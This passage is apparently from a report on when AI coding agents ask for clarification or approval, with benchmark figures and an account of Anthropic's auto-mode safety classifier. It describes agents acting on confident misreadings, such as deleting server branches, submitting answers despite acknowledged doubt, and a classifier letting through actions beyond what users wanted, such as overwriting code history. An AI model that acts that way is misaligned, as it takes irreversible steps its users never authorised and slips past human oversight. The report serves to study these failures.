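| Model | Gaps missed, database tasks | Needless questions, database tasks | Gaps missed, programming | Needless questions, programming |
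|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39 per cent when it had to ask for some of it. On programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69 to 9 per cent.

Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem, because an agent may have to explore before it can tell what is missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but could not inspect the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Answers are still often most useful early on. Since reading files and database tables usually changes nothing, a sensible compromise is to explore first and ask before making the first change.

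*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models newer than those in these two studies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 computer tasks. A language model played users who described each task in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding conditions. Average task completion fell from 69 per cent with the original instructions to 44 per cent with the users' versions. The agents asked 609 questions, of which only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the loss.

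Li and colleagues also found that an agent can lose points on a test for stopping when it should. One simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user gave the agent the highest rating, but the automatic check recorded a failure. Stops that users had asked for made up 11 per cent of the cases in which agents lost points. A developer who trained agents on such checks would teach them to skip the confirmation.

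Newer models seem to ask clarifying questions more often in ordinary chat. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), chat assistants averaged 24 per cent on a test of this, while the newest models scored between 62 and 81 per cent. The test involved no software tools, so it doesn't show whether an agent would stop before a harmful action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in deployment, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 turns, 35 per cent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13 per cent to clarify a vague request and 11 per cent to get approval before acting. These figures do not measure how often it should have asked but didn't, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude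 Code may stop at the wrong moments.

### Confident misreadings

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures in *HiL-Bench*. For the GPT models, wrong beliefs accounted for 76 to 88 per cent of reasoning failures in the database tasks. Giving these models a way to ask questions barely changed the pattern, because they rarely detected that anything was missing.

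Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45 per cent of what the study calls alignment failures. A confidence-based rule could help here by making the model ask a question when it has already expressed doubt. It is much less likely to help when the model holds a wrong belief and never doubts it. The study classified the models' written reasoning but did not compare it with their probabilities, so it can't show how many wrong beliefs a confidence threshold would have caught.

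In the branch example, KnowNo and SAUP would depend on probabilities that the model calculates from the text so far. Once the agent has written that it will delete old branches from the server, the matching command becomes very probable. SAUP's weights might not help either, since deleting old branches looks closely related to the request.

KnowNo is most likely to prompt a useful question at the start, if the model lists "look at local branches" and "look at branches on the server" as competing options. The agent would then ask before a harmless step, because the choice shows how it has understood the instruction. If the model considers only the server, the agent would not ask at this step.

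Better training may reduce such errors. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each needless or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

### Approving the action

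An action-based rule catches the branch deletion despite the confident misreading, and it need not interrupt people often. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged 0.8 per cent irreversible. An agent that asked for help only before those calls would ask about once every 125 calls.

Claude Code's original default was much broader, requiring approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requested actions were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

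Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fewer requests would probably help, but most testers missed the danger even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote.

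Users rejected plans far more often, turning down 39 per cent of those that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of these users may have preferred another approach. Still, a plan to "delete 14 branches from the shared server" gives the programmer a chance to notice the misreading, which a bare command may not. An approval request for an irreversible action should therefore include a plain description of what the action will affect.

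Anthropic's auto mode replaces routine approvals with a classifier, which checks actions that could do real damage. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions.

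In an earlier test on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. But it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. In one case, the user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

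The classifier can therefore misread an instruction just as the agent can. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode reportedly missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions. We can infer little about ordinary use from this second-hand account, but it suggests the same weakness. Requiring the agent to ask before every irreversible action avoids this weakness, but the agent then asks even when the user has already given exact instructions.

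A strict rule also needs a way to tell which actions are irreversible, and a command's name may not be enough. For example, "git reset --hard" discards changes that the programmer hasn't saved to the project's history. It may do no harm if there are no such changes, so auto mode checks for unsaved work first.

Files can be lost permanently even when no single action is irreversible. Suppose an agent moves files into a bin that empties itself after 30 days. Anyone can restore the files until then, so an agent that judges each action separately may never ask for help. To foresee the loss, the agent would have to predict that nobody will look in the bin before the files are deleted.
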